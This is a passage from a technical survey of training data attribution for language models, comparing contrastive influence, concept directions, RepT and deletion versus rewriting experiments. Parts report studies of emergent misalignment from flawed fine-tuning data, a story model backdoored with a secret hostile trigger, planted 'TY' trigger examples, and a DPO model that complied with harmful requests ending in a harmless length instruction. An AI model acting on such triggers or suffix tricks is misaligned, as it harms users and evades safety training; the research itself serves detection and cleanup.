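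For that test, they fine-tuned fresh, smaller models on the same text. They trained one version on every answer token, one with the loss masked on the 40% of tokens with the highest scores, and one with the loss masked on a random 40%. The masked tokens stayed in the text as context. Each model then answered eight non-medical questions 100 times, and GPT-4o graded the answers. They repeated the procedure with Qwen models, using scores from a fine-tuned Qwen.

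| Training | Llama 1B, misaligned answers | Llama 1B, mean alignment score | Qwen 1.5B, misaligned answers | Qwen 1.5B, mean alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.0% | 95.2 | 0.0% | 95.4 |
| All tokens | 8.6% | 74.1 | 4.5% | 79.4 |
| Random 40% ignored | 8.0% | 74.0 | 6.4% | 78.8 |
| Top 40% ignored | 0.4% | 93.5 | 0.1% | 95.5 |

The effect is much larger than the one Paulo and colleagues got by removing the most influential fifth of their examples. One likely reason is that masking tokens weakens the lesson in all the examples, but the experiments also differ in their fractions, models and grading rules.

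The comparison doesn't show whether the masked models learned much at all. The top 10% of tokens account for half of the total positive score, so the top 40% probably account for nearly all of it. Ignoring them removes most of what fine-tuning would have taught, and the resulting models have almost the same alignment scores as models with no fine-tuning. Masud and Parvez address this by measuring perplexity on wrong medical answers held back from training. For the Llama model, it was 12.5 with the top tokens ignored and 6.3 with full training. The increase was much smaller on medical terms than on words that express confidence, which they take as a sign that the model still learned the medical content. But they don't report the model's perplexity before fine-tuning for comparison, so we can't tell how much it learned. Asking the masked models medical questions would be a more direct test.

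Random masking is also a weak control. Since a log-probability can't exceed zero, a token's score can't exceed $-\log p_{\text{base}}$, which measures how surprising the token was to the original model. The two correlate at 0.68. Masking the top scores therefore removes more of the total loss than masking random tokens, and masking the most *surprising* 40% might work about as well. Masud and Parvez list this control and smaller masks as future work. Coalson and colleagues got a large effect from ignoring just 2% of the tokens. The misalignment results also come from only one training run per condition.

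In the Llama model, few of the high-scoring words were medical, while words that express assurance or play down a risk, such as "completely", "perfectly", "safe" and "unnecessary", were 2.4 times as common as in the data overall. They were still overrepresented in a comparison with equally surprising words only. This suggests that the model learned an overconfident manner more than false medical claims, which would fit the moderate correlation between overconfidence and influence in the study by Paulo and colleagues. In the Qwen model, however, most of this pattern disappeared after the adjustment for surprise, although masking worked just as well.

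### Restricting the query to the answer or the wrong token

Leaving prompt tokens out of the query loss is standard practice. Methods that select data for instruction tuning usually do the same for the training examples, as *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes. The gradient then reflects only what the model would learn from the answer. A narrower query includes only the loss on the token that contains the error.

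The relation between the two gradients gives a reason to expect this to help. The gradient of a whole answer is

$$g_q = \sum_t (1-p_t)\,\nabla\lambda_t ,$$

so each token counts in proportion to the model's doubt about it. Suppose the model gave "Scotland" a probability of 0.95 in the boat summary and gave "family" a probability of 0.2. The weights are 0.05 and 0.8, and "family" counts 16 times as much. Plain log-probability therefore gives the least weight to errors that the model makes confidently, which are often the ones worth tracing. Restricting the query to "Scotland" solves this, and using log-odds throughout the query would reduce it.

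A limited search found no study that measures how such a restriction alone affects precision. Yu and colleagues always use a single answer token in their own benchmark. For FTRACE-TREX, they leave out the formatting tokens before and after each answer, which the model predicts almost perfectly, but they report no comparison with those tokens included.

The closest evidence is qualitative and comes from *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), which presents a method that avoids the curvature matrix and can measure influence on one token of an answer at a time. The results for single tokens were consistently easier to interpret than those for whole answers, and they linked words with similar meanings or functions, such as countries with countries, years with years, and "service" with "serving". This is encouraging, but a link between two country names could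 reflect a shared topic rather than a shared error. The study compared only 400 training examples on a small model and doesn't report precision for this comparison.

Some of the results for contrastive scores may come from restricting the query to particular tokens. In the minimal pairs for reflexives, subtracting the raw gradients removes everything before the last word, just as restricting the query to that word would. Querying only the probability of "themselves", with no reference, might therefore have achieved part of the gain in precision that Sindlinger and colleagues got from the contrast. They normalised the gradients before subtracting, so the cancellation was not exact. They did not compare the two queries, though this would be easy to do.

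### Finding the first wrong token

The wrong token is obvious in a summary with a swapped place name, but often not in a long solution to a maths problem or a failed program, because later mistakes follow from earlier ones. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed a procedure for such cases. They attribute errors to input words and the model's internal states rather than to training data, but they also need a wrong token and a better alternative, as a restricted contrastive query does.

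Small Qwen3 models were tested on instruction following, maths, coding and the use of software tools. Four larger language models independently marked the first token at which each failed answer went wrong, and human annotators checked the cases in which at least two models agreed. On the first three tests, at least two models chose exactly the same token in 56% to 74% of cases. With a tolerance of three tokens, this rose to between 87% and 89%, and the annotators approved 86% to 97% of these choices.

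A tolerance of three tokens is loose for training data attribution. If the query measures a single token that falls two places too early, its gradient may have little to do with the error. Measuring a short span around the suspected token would be safer, though it would reintroduce some of the unrelated words.

Tan and colleagues chose the alternative from the model's ten most likely tokens at that position, taking the highest-ranked one that would correct the answer. If none would, they tried the top ten of a larger model from the same family, and if that also failed, they chose a token themselves. For example, one prompt asked for a travel itinerary without commas, and the model wrote a comma where " and" would have followed the instruction. They kept a pair of tokens only if the model reached a correct answer after the substitution and the wrong token's logit was more than 1 higher than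 the alternative's, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely as the alternative.

These rules excluded most failures. They left usable pairs for 41% of the failures in maths and only 17% to 21% in the other three tests. In three of the four tests, the most common reason for exclusion was the lack of a suitable alternative, which ruled out 67% of the failures in instruction following. The procedure therefore favours errors that a single token can fix. For other failures, a better answer to the whole prompt may be the only available reference.

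The difference that Tan and colleagues analyse carries over directly to training data. At a given position, the log-probability of each token is its logit minus a term that is the same for all tokens, so for a wrong token $w$ and a better one $r$,

$$\log p(w) - \log p(r) = z_w - z_r .$$

The gradient of this difference is the contrastive query gradient for one position. The exact choice of alternative may not matter much. In 12 cases, each tested with three other alternatives, an average of 7.5 of the ten input words that contributed most to the error stayed the same. Nobody has shown that a ranking of training documents would be equally stable.

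Some wrong tokens have no source in the training data. In one maths answer, the smallest Qwen3 model had calculated that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, then wrote 0 as the next digit instead of 1. The analysis of the model's internal states did not explain this choice. A contrast between the two digits would still produce a ranked list of training documents, but the mistake may be an arithmetic failure that no document caused.

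## Using a concept direction instead of a reference answer

No single corrected output can capture a trait such as flattery. One way to trace such a trait to training data is to grade many answers, as Paulo and colleagues did. Another is to measure the trait inside the model and look for the training examples that strengthen it.

When a language model processes a text, each layer represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A concept direction is a vector in the space of these activations that stands for a trait such as malice or sycophancy. The further a text's activations lie along the direction, the more strongly the text presumably expresses the trait. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues use such a direction to define the query.

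### The gradient of a concept

Let $a(x)$ be the activations at a chosen layer for a text $x$, and let $v$ be the concept direction. The method replaces the log-probability of the query with the activation along $v$:

$$f_v(x) = v^\top a(x), \qquad I_v(z) = \nabla f_v(x)^\top H^{-1} g_z .$$

The curvature matrix and the training gradient stay the same. A positive score means that training on $z$ pushes the activations for $x$ further along $v$. (The printed formula has the opposite sign because it uses the gradient of the training loss without a minus sign.) The method still needs a text $x$, so Kowal and colleagues sample answers from the fine-tuned model, rank them by how strongly they show the trait, and average the gradients of the top five. They don't need a better version of any of these answers.

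The directions for the main experiments come from a method that Runjin Chen and colleagues published in 2025 under the name persona vectors. The model answers the same questions under two instructions, one to show the trait and one to avoid it. *Persona Matters* (2026) describes a typical recipe with 20 questions and five variants of each instruction, in which a judge model discards answers that don't show the intended trait or aren't coherent. The direction is the difference between the mean activations of the two sets of answers, as Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, write it:

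$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad \nabla f_v(x) = \nabla\bigl(\mu_+^\top a(x)\bigr) - \nabla\bigl(\mu_-^\top a(x)\bigr).$$

The contrast is now between activations instead of gradients. Because $f_v$ is linear in $v$, the score is still a difference between two influences, one on how closely the activations match the mean of the trait answers and the other on how closely they match the mean of the other answers. Anything the two means share cancels out. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) keeps a question only if one answer clearly shows the trait and the other doesn't, so every topic is equally common on both sides. Coalson and colleagues' toxic and harmless averages were not balanced by topic in this way.

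The topic of $x$ can still affect the ranking. By the chain rule, $\nabla f_v(x) = J(x)^\top v$, where the matrix $J(x)$ describes how each parameter affects the activations for this text. A training example with similar wording probably depends on many of the same parameters, whether or not it shows the trait. The query also excludes all parameters after the chosen layer, since they can't affect its activations. For Qwen2.5-7B, Kowal and colleagues use layer 20 of 28, so the score misses any changes fine-tuning makes to the last eight layers.

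### Cheaper approximations

Two much faster methods follow if one simplifies the formula. Let $d_z$ be the gradient of $\log p(z)$ with respect to the activations at the chosen layer, so that the part of the training gradient that passes through this layer is $J(z)^\top d_z$. With the Hessian set to the identity,

$$I_v(z) \approx v^\top J(x)\,J(z)^\top d_z \approx v^\top d_z ,$$

where the last step also replaces $J(x)J(z)^\top$ with the identity matrix. The query text has now disappeared. The vector $d_z$ shows how the activations would have to change to make the training answer more likely. Projection Difference estimates this change by comparing the activations for the training answer $y$ with those for the model's own answer $y'$ to the same prompt $p$. Vector Filter leaves out the model's own answer:

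$$v^\top\bigl[a(p,y) - a(p,y')\bigr] \qquad\text{and}\qquad v^\top a(p,y).$$

Kowal and colleagues call these first-order approximations of their method, but the derivation is not rigorous. They replace $J(x)J(z)^\top$ with the identity for efficiency, and a difference between the activations for two texts is not a gradient. The approximations therefore need to be tested by experiment.

On the training side, Projection Difference subtracts the projection of the model's own answer to the same prompt, which matters when the prompt activates the direction. Suppose a sober answer about war crimes has a projection of 5 and the model's own answer has 4.5, while dangerous medical advice has 2 and the model's own advice has −1. Vector Filter ranks the war crimes answer first. Under Projection Difference, that answer scores 0.5 and the medical advice scores 3, so the medical advice ranks first.

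The table shows the time each method took to score 1,000 training examples, excluding the calculation of the curvature matrix.

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Plain influence | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection Difference | 142 seconds |
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds |

The full method needs the same training gradients as plain influence, so only the approximations save time. They also need no fine-tuned model, so a developer can use them to screen data before training.

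### Results on four fine-tuning datasets

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets that can cause emergent misalignment. The datasets contain extreme political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and wrong solutions to problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions. Half of each dataset is harmless. In one maths problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the flawed solution doubles 48 instead of halving it.

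They ranked the examples, removed the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked ones, and retrained the model. A judge model then scored the new model's answers from 0 to 100 for how evil they were. Concept Influence changed this score more than plain influence did on all four datasets. Projection Difference and Vector Filter also did better than plain influence on the opinions and the medical advice, but worse on the maths mistakes, where Vector Filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples. These two approximations measure whether a training text *expresses* the trait, so they work poorly on texts that cause the trait without expressing it, such as a solution that doubles a number by mistake.

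The ranking of methods changed with the trait and the model. For sycophancy in Qwen, Projection Difference was best on the opinions and the medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that subtracting the original model's own answers helped because that model was already somewhat sycophantic. On Llama-3.1-8B, plain influence did worse for both traits than the methods that use a direction.

Training on only the top 10 to 20% of examples could make a model more evil than training on everything. For insecure code, the score rose from about 1 to about 10. However, half of each full dataset is harmless, so any method that recognises the flawed half could produce part of this increase. Comparing the direction with plain influence gives better evidence for it, because both methods use the same training gradients, curvature and query answers. Their scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three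 of the datasets, so the choice of query changed the ranking substantially.

The baselines did not include contrastive influence. Concept Influence contains a contrast and plain influence doesn't, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement comes from using activations or from having a contrast. The missing comparison would be easy to run because constructing the direction already produces pairs of good and bad answers to the same questions. Paulo and Jaburi worked on both this study and the bad-advice study, which used a gradient contrast but did not test a concept direction.

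Kowal and colleagues also tested the methods on OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations for training chatbots. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on a test of conversational ability from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Vector Filter did best. Training on the 5% of the data it ranked as safest gave the same ability score and an evil score of 0.8. The differences in evil score are small on a scale of 100, but they suggest that Vector Filter, which needs the least compute, may be good enough for ordinary data cleaning.

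### Grouping the influential examples

To find what the influential examples have in common, Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active for any given text. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as criminality or tax law. An example belongs to a feature's group if it activates the feature above a threshold.

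They illustrate this with a question about taking revenge. The fine-tuned model recommended a black-market weapon, and its answer also mentioned identity verification, privacy and freedom of speech. With plain influence, the top groups concerned legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. With Concept Influence, the top groups concerned historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality, and most of their influence came from the flawed half of the data. Plain influence had apparently matched the answer's incidental content, as it did with the boat summary.

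Kowal and colleagues report that the top group under Concept Influence scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top group under plain influence. This ratio means little, since one score measures a change in an activation and the other a change in log-probability. In a more informative test, they removed whole groups of examples in order of influence and retrained the model. Concept Influence again changed the evil score more than plain influence did, especially when between 25% and 80% of the data was removed. Its top 20% of groups covered 70% of the examples, compared with about 50% for plain influence.

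Autoencoder features can also serve as directions, even when nobody knows what the model has learned to do wrong. A corrected output can't be used in that case, because someone has to see an error before correcting it. In a small test, Kowal and colleagues trained a 33-million-parameter story model to produce hostile text after a secret trigger. They compared features before and after this training and used the new ones as queries. The best set of features found the poisoned examples with an auPR of 0.946. Half of the data was poisoned, so a random ranking would score about 0.5.

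### A direction against a gradient contrast

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It examines OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers had trained it with DPO on 378,341 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. After this training, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests if they ended with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words", though it refused them without that instruction.

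For each of 150 prompts that triggered the behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri paired a harmful answer with a harmless one. They averaged the differences in activations between the two answers to get a direction. They then represented each training pair by the difference between the activations for its two answers, and ranked the training pairs by cosine similarity with the direction.

Their gradient baseline used the DPO loss on the same 150 pairs. Like the reward model's loss, this loss has a contrast built into its gradient, so the baseline is a form of contrastive influence. However, it has no curvature matrix and computes the gradients on a small adapter trained on 5% of the data. A language model that judged the toxicity of the answers provided a third ranking. The table shows how often the model gave harmful answers after retraining without the top-ranked pairs. Without any deletions, the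 rate was 7.63%.

| Pairs deleted | Random | Gradient contrast | Activation direction | Toxicity judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 6.78% | 3.75% | 5.13% | 3.48% |
| 12,000 | 8.18% | 3.10% | 3.30% | 3.90% |
| 30,000 | 6.67% | 5.78% | 2.86% | 3.61% |

The gradient contrast worked better for small deletions, and the concept direction worked better for large ones. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients measure local sensitivity, which becomes noisy further down the ranking, while activation similarity remains meaningful. But noise alone would not explain why the gradient result got worse between 12,000 and 30,000 deletions, since the larger set should contain the smaller one. Either the later deletions removed pairs that taught the model to refuse, or the training runs differ by chance. The results for random deletions also vary by 1.5 points.

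The direction took 12 hours of processor time, compared with 128 for the gradients. The direction seems the better choice for a broad clean-up of preference data. But the gradient contrast did better at the top of the ranking, which is the part that matters when looking for the few hundred sources of one error.

### Representation Gradient Tracing

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes Representation Gradient Tracing (RepT), another method that works with activations. It compares the wrong output with each training example at a single layer, without using a concept direction or a reference answer. The method comes from the four researchers who found that influence functions performed poorly on language models.

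To choose the layer, Li and colleagues run a small set of texts through the model and measure how similar each layer's activations are to those of the layer before. They take the layer where this similarity is lowest, or the last layer if there is no clear minimum. Each example then gets a signature made of two vectors. The first, $h_z$, contains the activations at the last token of the prompt. The second, $d_z$, is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the answer. The score is the cosine between the two signatures:

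$$\text{score}(z,q) = \frac{h_z^\top h_q + d_z^\top d_q}{\sqrt{\lVert h_z\rVert^2+\lVert d_z\rVert^2}\,\sqrt{\lVert h_q\rVert^2+\lVert d_q\rVert^2}} .$$

The term $d_z^\top d_q$ resembles what plain influence becomes under the simplifications that led to $v^\top d_z$, with the gradient of the wrong output in place of the direction $v$. The term $h_z^\top h_q$ measures how similar the prompts are. The formula doesn't rescale the two vectors, so the longer one has a larger effect.

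Li and colleagues tested RepT on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on mixtures of ordinary instructions and planted examples. In one test, the planted examples were harmful requests with compliant answers. In another, they were prompts beginning with "TY" with insulting answers. Each of the last two tests used 900 ordinary instructions and 100 examples with a factual error. The answers gave sodium's symbol, Na, instead of silver in one test, and Korea instead of Canada in the other. The baselines were six gradient-based methods, including TracIn and influence functions. The table shows the range of auPR values over the three models, using the best baseline for each model.

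| Planted examples | Share of data | RepT | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5% | 0.997–1.000 | 0.591–0.728 |
| Trigger "TY" | 5% | 1.000 | 0.050–0.113 |
| Silver to sodium | 10% | 0.988–0.998 | 0.588–0.723 |
| Canada to Korea | 10% | 0.932–0.962 | 0.540–0.748 |

RepT is also fast. With a fully fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, it took 0.43 hours, while the fastest baseline that could run took 140.

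These tests are much easier than the test with planted place names by Ladhak and colleagues, where the training data contained about one correct story for every corrupted one. Here, nearly all the examples about silver are wrong, because the other 900 examples are random general instructions. A method that only finds prompts about silver would therefore get an almost perfect score, and the signature may be doing only that. For example, the first token of the wrong answer "The element found at position 47 on the periodic table is Na" is "The". If the chosen layer is the last one, the gradient at that token contains no information about "Na", so the signature must depend mostly on the prompt.

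In the harmful-answer test, Li and colleagues found that the two vectors worked better together than either did alone, but they report this comparison only for that test. None of their baselines is a text search. Adding 100 correct answers about silver to the data would show whether RepT can separate the error from its topic. Li and colleagues also didn't delete the retrieved examples and retrain the model, so the high precision doesn't show that these examples caused the errors.

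After retrieving an example, RepT scores its tokens. Let $\hat d$ be a gradient scaled to length one. The score of training token $t$ is

$$\Bigl(\sum_i \hat d_{q,i}\Bigr)^{\!\top} \hat d_{z,t},$$

where $i$ runs over the tokens of the wrong answer. One backward pass per example provides the gradients for all its tokens. In the silver example, the highest scores fell on "Na" in the training answers. This is only an illustration, and Li and colleagues don't measure the precision of the token scores.

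Scaling each gradient to length one also helps by removing the confidence factor $1-p$ at the last layer, where each gradient comes from a single prediction. Yu and colleagues removed this factor by using log-odds. However, the sum gives every token of the wrong answer equal weight, including "element" and "periodic". A simple way to add a contrast would be to restrict the sum to "Na", or to subtract the gradient for "Ag" at the same position.

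### When a direction fits the error

A concept direction works well for an error that takes many forms. Suppose a chatbot praises a hopeless business plan, agrees that 17 is an even number, and calls a dull poem brilliant. Using a corrected poem review as the reference answer would mostly turn up training examples about poems. A sycophancy direction covers all three answers, and the user doesn't have to write a corrected version of any of them.

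But someone has to find the direction first, which may be difficult with some models. Zeng and colleagues tried to extract 53 traits from two open models. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write any "evil" answers, so they had no examples of that trait to average. They recovered a direction from a fine-tuned variant of the model instead. For four other general traits, adding the direction to gpt-oss-20b's activations had too little effect to confirm that it represented the trait.

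This kind of steering is a useful check before using a direction for attribution. When Xiao and Aranguri added their direction to the activations of the pre-DPO model, the model's compliance with harmful requests that had an extra instruction rose from 0% to 29%, but it complied with hardly any harmful requests that lacked one. The direction therefore seems specific to this behaviour. But Zeng and colleagues cite a proof that steering vectors are not uniquely identifiable, so passing this check doesn't prove that the direction is the right one.

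A direction can also include other traits. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found correlations between trait directions, such as those for agreeableness and openness. If the directions for sycophancy and friendliness had a cosine of 0.4, a training example that only made the model friendlier would score 40% as high as one that made it more sycophantic by the same amount. Deleting the top examples would then make the model less friendly as well as less sycophantic. Forcing the directions to be perpendicular would remove the overlap, but it made steering much less effective in that paper.

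Even a correct direction may select the wrong examples for a given purpose. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted a direction for unanswerable questions and compared it with plain influence as a way of choosing which training answers to rewrite. Replacing the answers with refusals had much less effect when they were selected with the direction than with influence. Luo and colleagues think that many of the answers selected with the direction were already refusals. Those examples showed the behaviour most clearly, so they had less room for change than the ones selected with influence.

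For a single wrong entity, a corrected output is a better choice than a concept direction. In the boat story, one could average the activations for summaries that mention Scotland and subtract the average for those that mention Wales. This would give a direction for Scotland, and Vector Filter would return correct stories about Edinburgh and Glasgow. But the mistake is a mismatch between the summary and the article, and the model may have no direction for "Scotland, although the article says Wales". A general direction for hallucination might exist, but it would lead to examples that teach the model to invent details of any kind. The corrected summary avoids both problems because it changes only the place name.

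## Whether editing the selected examples changes the model

A method can retrieve examples with the right content even if those examples didn't cause the behaviour. A search for the source of the boat error could return a hundred summaries that put Wales in Scotland, and deleting all of them might still leave the error in place. In the fact-tracing test of Yu and colleagues, a word search found most of the annotated sources but did not pick the most effective examples to delete. Researchers usually justify a new attribution method by how well it predicts the effect of retraining without an example. Yu and colleagues warn that a closer match doesn't guarantee better retrieval, because chance also affects the retrained models.

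### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

Luo and colleagues separated how they chose examples from how they changed them. They fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples from Tülu 3, a public collection of instructions and responses. The behaviour they studied was abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. Their query was the average log-probability of short refusals to 300 such questions, such as how long it will be before AI takes over the world. They computed influence using EK-FAC without a reference, so it is plain rather than contrastive influence.

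From each model's ranking, the researchers took the 1,600 highest-scoring and the 1,600 lowest-scoring examples. Each set was 2.5% of the data. In one high-ranked example, the response declines to give a social security number for Alice from Wonderland. In a low-ranked one, the response confidently compares two obscure musical works, although the user had asked whether the model knew them.

They then retrained each model from the same starting point, with the same data order, after making one of four changes to the selected examples: deleting them, doubling their weight, replacing their responses with refusals, or replacing their responses with phrases such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request." Random sets of the same size served as controls.

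Deleting or doubling the selected examples had weak, inconsistent effects on abstention, no better than doing the same to random examples and sometimes in the wrong direction. Using other weights or selecting half or twice as many examples didn't help. Rewriting the responses in the selected examples had a much clearer effect, which grew with the number of examples. The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions when the new responses were refusals.

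| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Highest-ranked rewritten | Lowest-ranked rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Choosing the examples by influence rather than at random added 2 to 16 percentage points, but the models also abstained more often on questions they should have answered. For OLMo2-7B, overall accuracy was 70.1% before rewriting and 70.2% and 70.0% after it, so rewriting made the model abstain more often without making it better at identifying when it should.

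Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B with refusals of harmful requests. The next table shows their results, averaged over five tests with harmful or jailbreak prompts. A higher score means a safer model. The model trained on the unaltered data scored 0.805.

| Change | Highest-ranked | Lowest-ranked | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.792 | 0.798 | 0.772 |
| Weight doubled | 0.786 | 0.800 | 0.799 |
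| Rewritten as refusals | 0.849 | 0.818 | 0.797 |
| Rewritten as compliance | 0.455 | 0.549 | 0.549 |

Deleting random examples lowered the score more than deleting the highest-ranked ones, which should have lowered it most. Rewriting examples again had larger effects than deleting them, though the ranking explains only part of those effects. Replacing random responses with compliant ones did as much damage as replacing the lowest-ranked ones. Rewriting the highest-ranked responses as refusals also made the model refuse more harmless requests, and its score on a test for such refusals fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

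### What a failed deletion means

Rewriting an example amounts to deleting the old version $z$ and adding a new one, $\tilde z$. To first order, the effect on the query is therefore proportional to

$$I(\tilde z,q) - I(z,q) = g_q^\top H^{-1}(g_{\tilde z} - g_z),$$

while deletion gives only $-I(z,q)$. Suppose a response has an influence of −0.2 on abstention and a refusal in its place would have an influence of 1. Deleting the example then has an effect of 0.2, and rewriting it has an effect of 1.2, most of which comes from the new text.

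The rewriting result is therefore evidence that influence scores identify relevant *prompts*, not that the original responses caused the behaviour. Luo and colleagues' other results are consistent with this. Both ends of the ranking had a higher proportion of examples related to unanswerable questions than the whole dataset, and selecting examples by the absolute value of their influence also worked well. When they calculated influence scores for the new refusals, the scores of the lowest-ranked examples rose most and changed from negative to positive.

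Deleting the selected examples may have no visible effect for at least three reasons: the method chose the wrong examples, the remaining data produces the same error, or the effect is too small to distinguish from chance differences between training runs. If deleting them reduces the error more than deleting random examples does, that is much stronger evidence that they contributed to it, as when Ladhak and colleagues reduced hallucinated names by deleting training summaries.

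Dai and colleagues also removed 2.5% of their data, and accuracy fell for every grammatical phenomenon, so the size of the deletion alone doesn't explain why it failed for Luo and colleagues. But the models of Dai and colleagues learned grammar from scratch, whereas those of Luo and colleagues had probably learned something about declining questions during pretraining. Dai and colleagues also used a contrastive query. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* has no such query, so we can't tell from it whether a contrast would have made deletion work. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes similar failures when filtering fine-tuning data for OLMo, with behaviours such as bold formatting and presenting both sides of an issue.

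The experiment on bad medical advice masked individual tokens, which resembles deletion, while the toxicity study penalised them, which is closer to rewriting.

For a factual error, the natural rewrite is a correction. One would change "Scotland" back to "Wales" in the suspected training summaries, retrain the model, and measure $\log p(q) - \log p(r)$. The expected effect is proportional to

$$(g_q-g_r)^\top H^{-1}(g_{\tilde z}-g_z),$$

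which has a contrast on both sides, so much of what the article and the rest of the summary contribute cancels in the training gradient too. Luo and colleagues did not test corrections of this kind. A suitable control would add the same number of correct summaries about Wales elsewhere in the data, since correct text might reduce the error wherever it appears.

### Chance differences between training runs

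In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li and colleagues give three reasons for their poor results. The product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient is only approximate for a large model, fine-tuning may not have converged, and a change in the parameters need not correspond to a change in behaviour. Contrastive scores use the same formula, so they have all three problems.

Retraining is the usual check on these scores, but two runs on the same data produce different models if they start from different random parameters or process the examples in a different order. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats training as drawing one model from a distribution. Deleting an example usually shifts this distribution very little. On this account, leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy", and a weak correlation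 with it doesn't prove that influence functions have failed.

A rough calculation shows how many runs such a test might need. Suppose the log-probability of an error varies between runs with a standard deviation $\sigma = 0.1$, and deleting one example lowers it by $\delta = 0.01$ on average. With $n$ runs on each dataset, the standard error of the difference is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For the effect to reach two standard errors,

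$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = 800 .$$

If 50 examples each have the same effect and their effects add up, deleting them all would lower the log-probability by 0.5, which would be visible with a single run on each dataset. This is a good reason to test groups of examples.

A contrast may also reduce the noise. If the log-probabilities of the wrong and the corrected answer each have a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs, and their correlation is 0.9, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.045. Detecting the same effect would then take 160 runs on each dataset instead of 800. These numbers are invented, but anyone with several trained models could measure the real correlation.

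Looking only at the average can also miss changes in variability. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found one training point whose removal shifted the average prediction most, and another whose removal barely shifted the average but made the predictions vary much more between runs. Similarly, a document could affect how reliably a model gets a fact right without much affecting its average performance.

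Their framework also justifies influence functions without requiring a unique minimum. It uses unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of an example's weight through every training step. For runs that settle in a local minimum, the result converges to the influence formula plus a component in directions where the loss is flat. On a small regression task, the correlation between the two reached about 90% late in training. The proof requires a shrinking learning rate and sufficiently fast convergence, among other conditions. A language model that sees most of its pretraining data once may be far from meeting these conditions.

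Repeated retraining can still reveal real effects. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) reports that deleting the images its method ranked highest changed an image-generating model more systematically than deleting the same number of random images.

### Further training as a test

Someone who has only the finished model can't repeat its training. For this case, *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes further training as the standard of comparison. This means training the model further on the full dataset and, separately, on the dataset without one example, then comparing the outputs. The run on the full dataset is necessary because few models have fully converged, so further training changes their outputs even when no example is removed. Averaging over many random data orders reduces the noise.

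Wei and colleagues also derived a version of the influence function for a model that hasn't converged. Let $\ell$ be the training loss on $z$, $\Delta\theta$ the distance the parameters would still move in further training on the full dataset, and $\lambda$ the small constant on the diagonal. Lowering the weight of $z$ by $\epsilon$ then changes the parameters by approximately

$$\epsilon\,(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\bigl(\nabla\ell + \nabla^2\ell\;\Delta\theta\bigr).$$

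The sum in the second bracket approximates the gradient that $z$ would have after that movement. Existing methods leave out the $\Delta\theta$ term, and so did Wei and colleagues in their main experiments.

Wei and colleagues tested eight methods on small networks for four tabular datasets, an image classifier, and a version of the language model BERT that classifies the sentiment of sentences. They compared each method's scores for 50 or 100 training examples with the effects of leaving those examples out of further training, averaged over 100 data orders. On the tabular data, plain gradient products matched these effects well at first, but less well as training continued. Influence functions were steadier, but never came as close as the gradient products at their best. On images and text, the match was much weaker for every method, and Wei and colleagues concede that one could argue there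 was none.

A simple calculation suggests why the gradient products decay. If the loss is quadratic with curvature $h$ in some direction, $t$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ turn a small constant gradient component $g$ into a displacement of

$$\frac{1-(1-\eta h)^t}{h}\,g .$$

After a few steps this is about $\eta t g$, which ignores the curvature, as gradient products do. After many steps it approaches $g/h$, as in the influence formula. Suppose the learning rate is 0.001, and the curvature is 100 along the topic direction and 1 along the error direction. Both directions have the same weight after one step, but the error direction has 63 times as much after 1,000 steps. The right ranking of training examples therefore depends on how much further the model will be trained.

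The same test would work for a contrastive score if one measured the difference between the two log-probabilities, but Wei and colleagues measured only the loss on test examples. They also stress that further training measures how sensitive the finished model is to an example, not how much the example originally contributed.

### How far attribution methods agree

If different methods estimated the same effect well, their rankings would be similar. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on five datasets. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from other models, or shared words. The comparison covered 1,000 random documents for each combination of model and dataset.

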